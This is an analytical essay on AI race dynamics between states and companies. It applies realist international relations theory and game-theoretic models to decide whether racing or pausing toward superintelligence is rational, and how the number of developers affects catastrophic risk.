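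Bensinger's rule works for the would-be dictator but not for Byrnes's own example, in which two countries at war each use AI to win, both systems do roughly what their generals ask, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Byrnes accepted that this was neither an accident nor misuse as he defined them, and agreed that the two categories were not a good dichotomy for risks of this kind. Krueger is therefore right that the division is incomplete, though Byrnes is right that it usefully separates risks by what the people in charge intended, which the term "structural" does not do.

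### Adding up shares of risk

Causes at different levels usually combine. Waltz wrote that the effects of structure have to be "added to the unit-level explanations" of earlier realists, meaning that both kinds of cause are at work. This is compatible with Singer's warning against adding statements from different levels, by which he meant that a scholar cannot total up generalizations about them as though they were separate facts. Outside pressure can also change a state or company internally, which makes the causes even harder to separate.

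Explanations from different levels compete when they predict different results for the same comparison. If pressure from rivals were enough to explain why Uber used a single safety driver, Cruise should have used a single safety driver too.

Because the causes combine, nobody can assign each one a separate share of the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a race that leads a company to spend less on security, after which someone steals its AI system and uses it to do harm. Suppose the chance of poor security is 50 per cent with the race and 10 per cent without it, and that poor security leads to a theft and a catastrophe one time in five. The risk of catastrophe is then 10 per cent with the race and 2 per cent without it.

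| Remedy | Remaining risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| End the race | 2% | 80% |
| Make good security compulsory | 0% | 100% |
| Stop every would-be thief | 0% | 100% |

The reductions add up to 280 per cent because several remedies can each prevent the same catastrophe. Either an attentive driver or better software might have saved Elaine Herzberg, for example. Each figure can help someone decide what to do, but none is a share of the total risk. Once good security is compulsory, ending the race doesn't reduce this particular risk any further, though it may still reduce others. Krueger's claim that most of the risk is structural makes sense if it means that better incentives would remove most of it, but better engineering might also remove a large part.

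Adding is more reasonable when the categories are separate catastrophes instead of causes of the same one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advanced AI brings several independent catastrophic risks, so a country that aligned its systems would still face the others. Three statistically independent risks of 5 per cent each would give a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, chance of at least one catastrophe. But a race could make all three more likely, so listing "the race" as a fourth risk would count part of the danger twice.

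Separate risks can affect one another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current methods of aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although they think methods without this drawback are possible in principle. Suppose the risk from misalignment is 6 per cent, the risk from misuse is 4 per cent, and the two can't both happen. A method that halves the first risk but raises the second by half lowers the total only from 10 to 9 per cent. Someone who looked only at each risk's share of the total, and not at how the risks interact, would have expected 7 per cent.

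## The argument that states are forced to race for advanced AI

People who want their country to race for advanced AI often argue that it has no choice, because a government that slowed down would fall behind one that did not. On this argument, each government has to hurry even if all would prefer a slower pace. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled people at most mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) report in *The Manhattan Trap* that this view is gaining influence in American politics. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

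The argument resembles Waltz's account of why states arm. It has four premises:

1. No authority above states can enforce a limit on AI development.
2. The first state to build a sufficiently advanced AI system could gain a decisive advantage over all the others.
3. A state cannot credibly promise that it would not exploit such an advantage.
4. A state cannot observe a rival's progress well enough to be sure that the rival is holding back.

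Supporters conclude that each state must race. This conclusion also requires a premise they seldom state, that losing would be worse than the dangers of racing. Most of the disagreement is about this unstated premise and the second premise.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from the same premise. They write that states rely on their own strength because there is no central authority and they can't be certain others will help, and that they compete to protect themselves rather than to dominate. AI might give one state either of two advantages. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, leaving rivals at that state's mercy.

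Yet they do not conclude that states should race for such a monopoly. They expect a state that fears a rival's monopoly to sabotage the rival's project, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres, and they think this threat could deter everyone from trying. The premises therefore imply that a threatened state has a reason to act, but racing is only one of its options.

### The commitment problem

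The third premise comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, he asked why states fight when some settlement would leave both sides better off than war would. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A settlement can fail because one side will later have a reason to break it, and nobody will be able to stop that side.

Suppose two evenly matched states, A and B, are disputing something worth 100. War would do 10 worth of damage to each, so each expects a net gain of 40 from fighting. A is about to finish a weapon that will raise its chance of victory to 90 per cent. It offers B a permanent share of 45, which would leave both better off than a war now. But once A has the weapon, B can expect nothing from a war (10 per cent of 100, minus 10 in damage), so A could demand everything. B can foresee this and may prefer to fight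 at once, even if A's present leaders mean what they say.

Fearon used the commitment problem to explain war, but B could also respond by building the same weapon, which makes the problem an argument for racing. The argument depends on how far the weapon would shift the balance. If it raised A's chance of victory only to 55 per cent, B could still expect 35 from a war next year, and A could not force B to accept much less. A small lead in AI creates only a small commitment problem, so the third premise matters much less if the second is false.

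### Offensive and defensive realism

Realists agree that anarchy makes states look after themselves, but they disagree about how much power a state should want. John Mearsheimer set out offensive realism in his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. He starts from conditions that realists generally accept, such as anarchy and uncertainty about others' intentions, and adds that great powers act rationally. He concludes that the strongest state is the safest, so a great power should gain power over its rivals whenever it can do so without unacceptable losses. Mearsheimer thought that no state could dominate the whole world, mainly because armies struggle to cross oceans, and that great powers therefore try to dominate their own regions.

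A decisive lead in AI might remove that obstacle. Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI and global hegemony in a 2019 book chapter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the chapter for the point that a state with such a lead could replace anarchy with hierarchy. An offensive realist would see reason to race both to become that state and to avoid living under it.

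Defensive realists think states usually need only enough power to be secure. Seeking dominance tends to be self-defeating if other states balance against a stronger rival, as Waltz expected and as they did against Napoleon's France. Charles Glaser argued in his 1994 article *Realists as Optimists* that cooperation can be a form of self-help. A state that arms may lose the arms race. Even if it keeps up, it may frighten its rival into becoming more dangerous, while restraint can show that its aims are limited.

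Defensive realism does not always recommend restraint, though. Jervis and Glaser would expect even states that want only security to compete hard when attacking is easier than defending and offensive preparations look the same as defensive ones. Both conditions would probably hold if a lead in AI were decisive.

The two schools may therefore disagree less about superintelligence than about ordinary weapons. Defensive realists expect other states to restrain a strong one, but they could not do so if the winner of the race could disarm them all. Mearsheimer's great powers want power to survive, so offensive realism gives them no reason to build a system that might destroy its makers. Both schools' advice depends mostly on whether a lead would be decisive and how dangerous the race would be.

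### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue against a race by appealing to realist concerns about the balance of power, war and survival. They see three dangers for the United States: it might lose the race, it might provoke a war, or somebody might build a superintelligence that no human can control.

The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, so two rivals might each believe they would win. A race could also tempt weaker nuclear powers to automate launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. And a state that saw its rival pulling ahead might attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues doubt such an attack would happen soon, because officials tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. They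 think the danger would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly, and they add that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

The danger of losing control is most relevant to the unstated premise. Rendall and colleagues hold that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. A race would leave less time and money for safety research and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the winner as much as the loser.

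This danger also gives rivals a common interest. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, although realists often treat one state's gain as another's loss. Each state therefore has a reason to give away methods for keeping AI under control, even to an adversary it distrusts. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. States can share such methods under anarchy because neither side has to rely on a promise.

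Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the danger of losing control was a reason to race. He argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work near the end, and that Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not attack first and that the American government would care enough about safety to use the time. They also warn that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. His plan also faces the commitment problem, since China would have to accept a regime run by a country that had just gained the power to dictate its terms.

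Aschenbrenner is right that a developer with a rival close behind has less time for safety than one with a long lead. But trying to build a long lead may make the rival hurry. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is racing for superintelligence. Their argument is strongest if China is not racing, because otherwise American restraint would remove only part of the danger.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

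The claim that states must race even though all would prefer not to describes a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, such as the stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to.

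"The Manhattan Trap" argues that the assumptions of people who favour racing imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. They assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If the advantage would be decisive, rivals have good reason to attack before the project is complete. Only very rapid progress would produce such an advantage, and developers are most likely to lose control when progress is rapid. Even a successful project would give a few people enough power over their own country to threaten its democracy.

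In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since 10 is more than 2, but a state that expects its rival to race should race too. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice whenever the rival has more than a one in nine chance of holding back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

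They accept that racing can sometimes be rational. Suppose American officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that their own project ends in loss of control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if they don't. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, racing is the safer choice for them. If an agreement lowered the 20 per cent to 5, holding back would be safer. The first premise matters because no authority can guarantee that the figure will stay low.

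Katzke and Futerman chose their payoffs to illustrate a trust dilemma, so the example cannot prove that states are in one. An official who thinks loss of control is unlikely and victory is very valuable could put the payoff for racing alone at 12 instead of 2, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

### A model of the choice to race or pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a model in which two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each decide once whether to race or pause. The kind of game they are in depends on how bad it would be to lose control. Winning is completely safe if the winner paused, but if it raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both states, a figure the researchers base on surveys of AI experts.

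A state gets 1 for a safe victory and 1 − *W* for a safe defeat. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and at 1 the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe both states get −*C*. If both make the same choice, the Frontrunner's chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = 0.15/σ.

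Consider two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with Δ = 0, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2. Let *C* be 1, which means that a catastrophe is as much worse than defeat as victory is better. *B* is then 0.75, and a state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67.9 per cent. Its expected payoff is 0.679 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1), or about 0.475. The same method gives a state's other payoffs:

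| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.500 | 0.219 |
| State races | 0.475 | 0.275 |

The best reply is to do whatever the rival does, so this is a trust dilemma. It is a fragile one, because a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 70 per cent likely to pause. If *C* is 2 instead of 1, that threshold falls to 6 per cent. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that a worse catastrophe makes imperfect trust sufficient, but the result depends heavily on *C*, which nobody can measure.

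For these two states, the model gives three ranges:

- If *C* is below 0.76, racing is the best reply whatever the rival does, and the forced-race argument holds.
- If *C* is between 0.76 and 2.16, each state should pause if the other does and race if the other does.
- If *C* is above 2.16, pausing is the best reply even to a rival that races.

One can also vary the probability of catastrophe while holding *C* at 1 and the speed gained by racing constant. Racing then stops being the best reply to a paused rival when the risk of losing control passes about 13 per cent. It stops being the best reply to a racing rival at about 22 per cent, if both run the same risk.

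A gap between the two states changes the result. If Δ is 0.2 and *C* is still 1, the Frontrunner has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The Frontrunner then does best to pause whether the Laggard races or pauses, while the Laggard does best to race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. This result is awkward for Americans who favour a race, since they usually believe that their country is ahead, and here only the state that is behind does best to race.

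In the model's "pause," one of the two states still builds superintelligence and wins, but more slowly and without risk, so the results have little bearing on a permanent ban. Assuming perfect safety also makes pausing more attractive than it would really be. The states choose only once, so neither can respond to what the other does later.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly believe that losing control of AI would be very harmful, and that this belief would make a moratorium easier to sustain. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is good evidence that experts and the public are concerned, but weaker evidence that the officials who would have to order a pause are, since, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the Trump administration has announced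 that it is pursuing "global AI dominance".

### Would a lead be decisive?

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power to give a decisive advantage, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

The best recent evidence on the speed of progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over eleven weeks, a small team examined internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current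 speed-up to help from AI. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

If the acceleration feeds on itself, a sudden leap becomes more likely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation would produce superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up, because Anthropic also had good reason to give its researchers more computing power for experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both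 makes it twice as fast. If he is right, a country that is short of chips would find it hard to turn better AI researchers into a runaway lead.

Faster progress does not necessarily mean a longer lead, either. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. If it moves twice as fast as its rival for a year, its lead will grow to eighteen months, measured at the rival's pace. But if both double their speed, the rival will reach the leader's present position in three months instead of six. METR's findings make a sudden leap more plausible, but they don't show that only one country would make it.

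They do offer some support for the fourth premise. The published version lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. METR faced limits on what it could see even though it had been invited in, and a foreign government would normally see much less.

A new capability also has to reach armies and factories before it changes the balance of power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect this to be slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* restates their argument that companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability has much economic effect. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread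 slowly.

The normal-technology view is more convincing for the economy as a whole than for a government that feels threatened, because fear of war can speed up adoption, as it did with Sweden's railways. It is also more convincing for drones than for cyberweapons, which don't need factories. But slow adoption in even part of the economy or the armed forces would give rivals time to respond.

Fearon addressed the nuclear condition in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned the volume. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let one state conquer another that has nuclear weapons. To do so safely, the attacker would have to destroy all of those weapons first or stop every one that the defender launched. Destroying them first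 would require finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same time, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, or even hide bombs in the attacker's country beforehand. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is fairly secure against an American invasion because it can retaliate.

Fearon gives no probabilities, but a simple calculation shows how hard it is to destroy every weapon. Suppose the defender has a hundred weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the chance for each weapon is 99.9 per cent, the figure rises to about 90 per cent, which still leaves about a one in ten chance that at least one weapon survives. The failures might not be independent,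 however, because an attack on command networks could disable many weapons at once. Fearon's answer is to isolate those networks more thoroughly.

He concedes that AI could matter greatly in conventional war. For instance, better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and a one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could be very valuable for a time. But he concludes that a decisive lead is too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so an exaggerated fear of a rival's AI could still lead to an attack.

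Rendall and colleagues object to Fearon's doubts about defining superintelligence. They argue that a threat can be real even when it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it does not support the case for racing. Fearon points out that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it, so racing for it would make little sense.

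Fearon's argument also affects the result of Roussel and colleagues' model, because a loser that keeps its nuclear deterrent keeps much of what it values. If a safe defeat is worth half as much as a safe victory, *W* is 0.5 instead of 1. For two equally capable states, racing is then never the best reply to a paused rival, even if losing control does no harm beyond the loss of the prize. If the rival races, pausing becomes the better reply once *C* exceeds 0.58, compared with 2.16 when the winner takes everything.

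## The number of great powers and the number of leading AI developers

Roussel and colleagues' model of the race has two players, and most arguments about the United States and China also assume two. In practice several companies build the leading AI systems, and a race among five may be more or less dangerous than a race between two. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about a similar question, whether the world is safer with many great powers or with few. They call the number of great powers the polarity of the system. A system with one great power is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with three or more is multipolar.

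### Many powers or two

Deutsch and Singer (1964) make the classic case for many powers in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. A system of *n* powers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair, three form three and five form ten. Each pair can trade and negotiate as well as quarrel. Two states that disagree about a border may need each other's help against a third, and such ties make it harder for the system to split into two hostile camps.

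Deutsch and Singer also supposed that a state must concentrate some minimum of attention on another before a dispute between them turns into war. Two great powers can watch each other constantly, but each of five can give each of the others only a quarter of its attention on average. Deutsch and Singer applied similar reasoning to arms races. In a bipolar world, each power has to assume that its rival's new weapons are meant for it, while in a multipolar world some of a rival's new weapons are probably meant for somebody else.

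But more pairs also mean more chances of war. Suppose two powers that give each other their full attention have a 1 per cent chance of war in a year. Five powers form ten pairs, and each power divides its attention equally among the other four. If the risk for a pair falls in proportion to attention, the ten pairs together have about a 2.5 per cent chance of war, so the larger system is more dangerous. If the risk falls with the square of attention, the total is only about 0.6 per cent. Deutsch and Singer's conclusion therefore depends on attention having a very strong effect on the risk of war, and nobody has measured that effect.

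Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several, first in a 1964 article, *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, and again in chapter 8 of *Theory of International Politics* (1979). When there are only two, each knows that the other is its main danger and that no other state will deal with it. Among several powers, each may leave a threat to the others, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union did with Hitler in the 1930s. Each also depends on its allies. In 1914 Germany felt unable to let Austria-Hungary collapse, so a quarrel in the Balkans became a general war. In the two-power world of 1956, the United States could oppose its allies Britain and France over Suez without endangering itself.

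Uncertainty also grows with the number of great powers. In his 2000 essay, Waltz added that states in a multipolar system have to estimate how strong and united each possible coalition would be. Five powers can divide into two opposing camps in fifteen ways, and two powers in only one. Waltz conceded that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he thought this a smaller danger than miscalculation, because overreaction wastes money and leads to limited wars, while miscalculation can lead to a war among the great powers.

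The two sides also meant different things by stability. For Deutsch and Singer, a system is stable if it keeps its essential features, no state comes to dominate, most states survive and no large war breaks out. In 1979 Waltz called a system stable if it remained anarchic and the number of great powers did not change much. By that standard, multipolar Europe was stable for centuries despite its wars. Waltz accepted this in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. He wrote that the multipolar world had been stable but prone to war, and the bipolar one peaceful but less stable.

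The Soviet collapse left one great power. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that this was the most peaceful arrangement because the American lead was too large for any state or coalition to challenge. He expected great powers to stop fighting over leadership and misjudging the balance of power. Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that unipolarity prevents only wars between great powers. A weak state in a dispute with the dominant power has no other great power to protect it, so it may resist or seek nuclear weapons. By then, the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended. The two claims are compatible because Wohlforth was mainly concerned with great powers and Monteiro with weaker states.

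Statistical tests have not settled the matter. In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared wars among the major powers with the concentration of power, using the formula that Milner and Solstad later applied to technology. Concentrated power was associated with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth. The Cold War is also the only clear case of bipolarity in modern times, and it coincided with the spread of nuclear weapons. With a single case, no statistical method can separate the effects of bipolarity from those of nuclear weapons.

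### A model with any number of teams

AI researchers have mostly studied the question with mathematical models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out an early one that many later models build on:

1. Each of *n* teams has a level of skill at building AI, which the model draws at random between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
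3. The team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety, builds the first AI.
4. That AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means differences in skill matter much more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners.

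Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, the chance of disaster is higher by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, or *se*/µ = 1/*n*. The level of safety is then µ/(*en*), and the risk of disaster is

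1 − µ/(*en*),

or zero if µ is at least *en*. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter to it. With µ and *e* both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks at an enmity of 1:

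| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, five teams are safer than two, because only unskilled teams cut corners on safety and the best of five teams is seldom unskilled. When teams know everyone's skill, five teams are more dangerous. The leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind, and the top two teams are usually closer in a race of five than in a race of two. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information can be dangerous, since teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's skill, including their own.

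Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. Under complete ignorance, the risk depends only on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. Five companies whose managers would merely be disappointed to lose could therefore be no more dangerous than two hostile governments.

### Where later models disagree

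In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. State *i* wins with probability

e^(*mk*_i) / (e^(*mk*_i) + e^(*mk*_j)),

where *k* is its skill minus its safety and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. When *m* is large, they confirm the earlier result that states are more dangerous if they know each other's skill. When *m* is smaller, the result reverses. States that find they are far apart compete less, and those that find they are close gain little by cutting corners. In their main illustration the reversal comes at an *m* of about 6. At that value, a lead worth a tenth of what a state could gain by dropping all precautions gives it a 65 per cent chance of winning.

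Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as one of their historical cases. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had forty intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that secrecy can lead a state that thinks it is behind to take more risks. The case also poses a problem for Waltz, because each side had only one serious rival to watch and the Americans still badly overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

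A race can be more dangerous when one state is behind than when the states are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. But a capable and very hostile laggard will gamble on an unsafe version while it is behind, and catching up then lowers the shared risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people behave this way. Participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development, though this analysis was not planned beforehand, and a participant's unsafe choices put only that participant at risk.

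In most models of companies, more competitors mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and shift resources towards speed as the number of firms grows. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

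Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates the risk of catastrophe in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The risk is 53 per cent with two companies, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. It rises because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and each new rival is another competitor from which it can win customers. Gan measures these incentives by the cut in cumulative hazard that would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard *H* is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The cut needed is 0.05 for two companies, 0.083 for three and 0.106 for four. For three companies facing a 75 per cent risk, a cut of 0.083 lowers the probability of catastrophe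 by only about 2 percentage points. If a common rule slowed all the companies together, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough to make the extra month worthwhile.

The 75 per cent for three companies is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the figures show how risk might change with the number of companies rather than how large it is. For these figures, Gan also assumes that the danger is the same for any number of companies developing at the same pace. If each extra company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each company may slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five companies, because there are more sources of danger.

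*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also delay a release, because firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. This is an advantage of having several developers, but only when the first failure is small enough for the others to survive it.

The warning about too much information may not hold when developers can respond to each other. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information to judge how close the race is but not to reciprocate restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep developing until each decides to stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will go. If each finds out too slowly, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stopped would fall behind before its rival followed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*,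 Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release.

The limit in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more than two firms when they see each other's decisions immediately, but when news is delayed, a firm with more rivals waits longer to hear from all of them. Suppose all the firms stop on the same day and news of each stop arrives at random and independently, after a month on average. A firm with one rival waits an average of one month for confirmation. A firm with four rivals waits an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1 months, to hear from all of them.

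### Counting the developers

In late 2026 the strongest public AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. There could therefore be two poles, counting countries, or at least four, counting the three American companies and their Chinese rivals. Other counts are larger. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September 2026, but one of them was Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists many more "frontier" laboratories, including a German company that makes image generators and a French one that had only just started.

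Realists have the same difficulty in deciding which states are great powers. A sensible test of whether a developer counts in a race is whether others would change their pace if it changed its own. The German image company fails that test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably pass it, though their public models are an imperfect guide to where they stand. For example, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, more powerful than the company's Astra model, produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics.

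The people involved describe two races, one between states and one between companies. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told companies that wanted a slowdown, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Axios reports. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men to introduce their model of competing firms. Washington could enforce an agreement among American companies but could not enforce one on China.

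How far China counts as an independent competitor depends partly on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington regarded distillation as the main reason the gap between the two countries had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters that it was only one of several reasons.

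The dispute matters for Bessent's argument. A developer that depends on copying American models can come close to them but will struggle to pass them. If the American official is right, an American slowdown would also slow China's progress, so officials who blame distillation for most of that progress have less reason to say that the United States cannot slow down. If Chinese companies advanced mainly through their own research, they could continue without American models to copy, and Bessent's fear of being overtaken is more reasonable.

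Copying also reduces the reward for being first. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Distillation is a poor substitute for immediate publication because it happens after a delay and against the leader's wishes. A leader might respond by moving faster and keeping its best models private.

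### Merging Western efforts

If more developers mean more danger, governments could try to reduce their number. Armstrong and his co-authors thought the most helpful way to do this was to encourage teams to merge. Some Americans want a single national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, and others have proposed combining the efforts of several Western countries.

A single project would end the race among the companies that joined it. They could pool their chips and researchers, and one team could guard the most dangerous models. A long lead over China would also leave time for safety tests, as Aschenbrenner argued. The effect of pooling depends on how many competitors remain. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up development but makes the outcome safer only when there are few firms.

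Merging could also make supervision easier. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider an international monopoly, in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI. They think it would need less intrusive inspections than an agreement that let every country keep its own program, but might weaken national sovereignty. They leave open whether it is the most feasible choice. A Western project would be a monopoly only within the West, so its members would still have to watch China.

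One objection to merging projects is that it would remove the less hostile rivalries. Google has invested heavily in Anthropic, so it would gain something if Anthropic won. The United States and China have much less to gain from each other's success. In *Racing to the Precipice*, four teams with an enmity of 0.5 face the same risk as two with an enmity of 1. A merger that left only a Western project and a Chinese one would halve the number of competitors, but the risk might not fall at all if those two were the most hostile pair. China might also see a state-backed project as a military threat and speed up its own.

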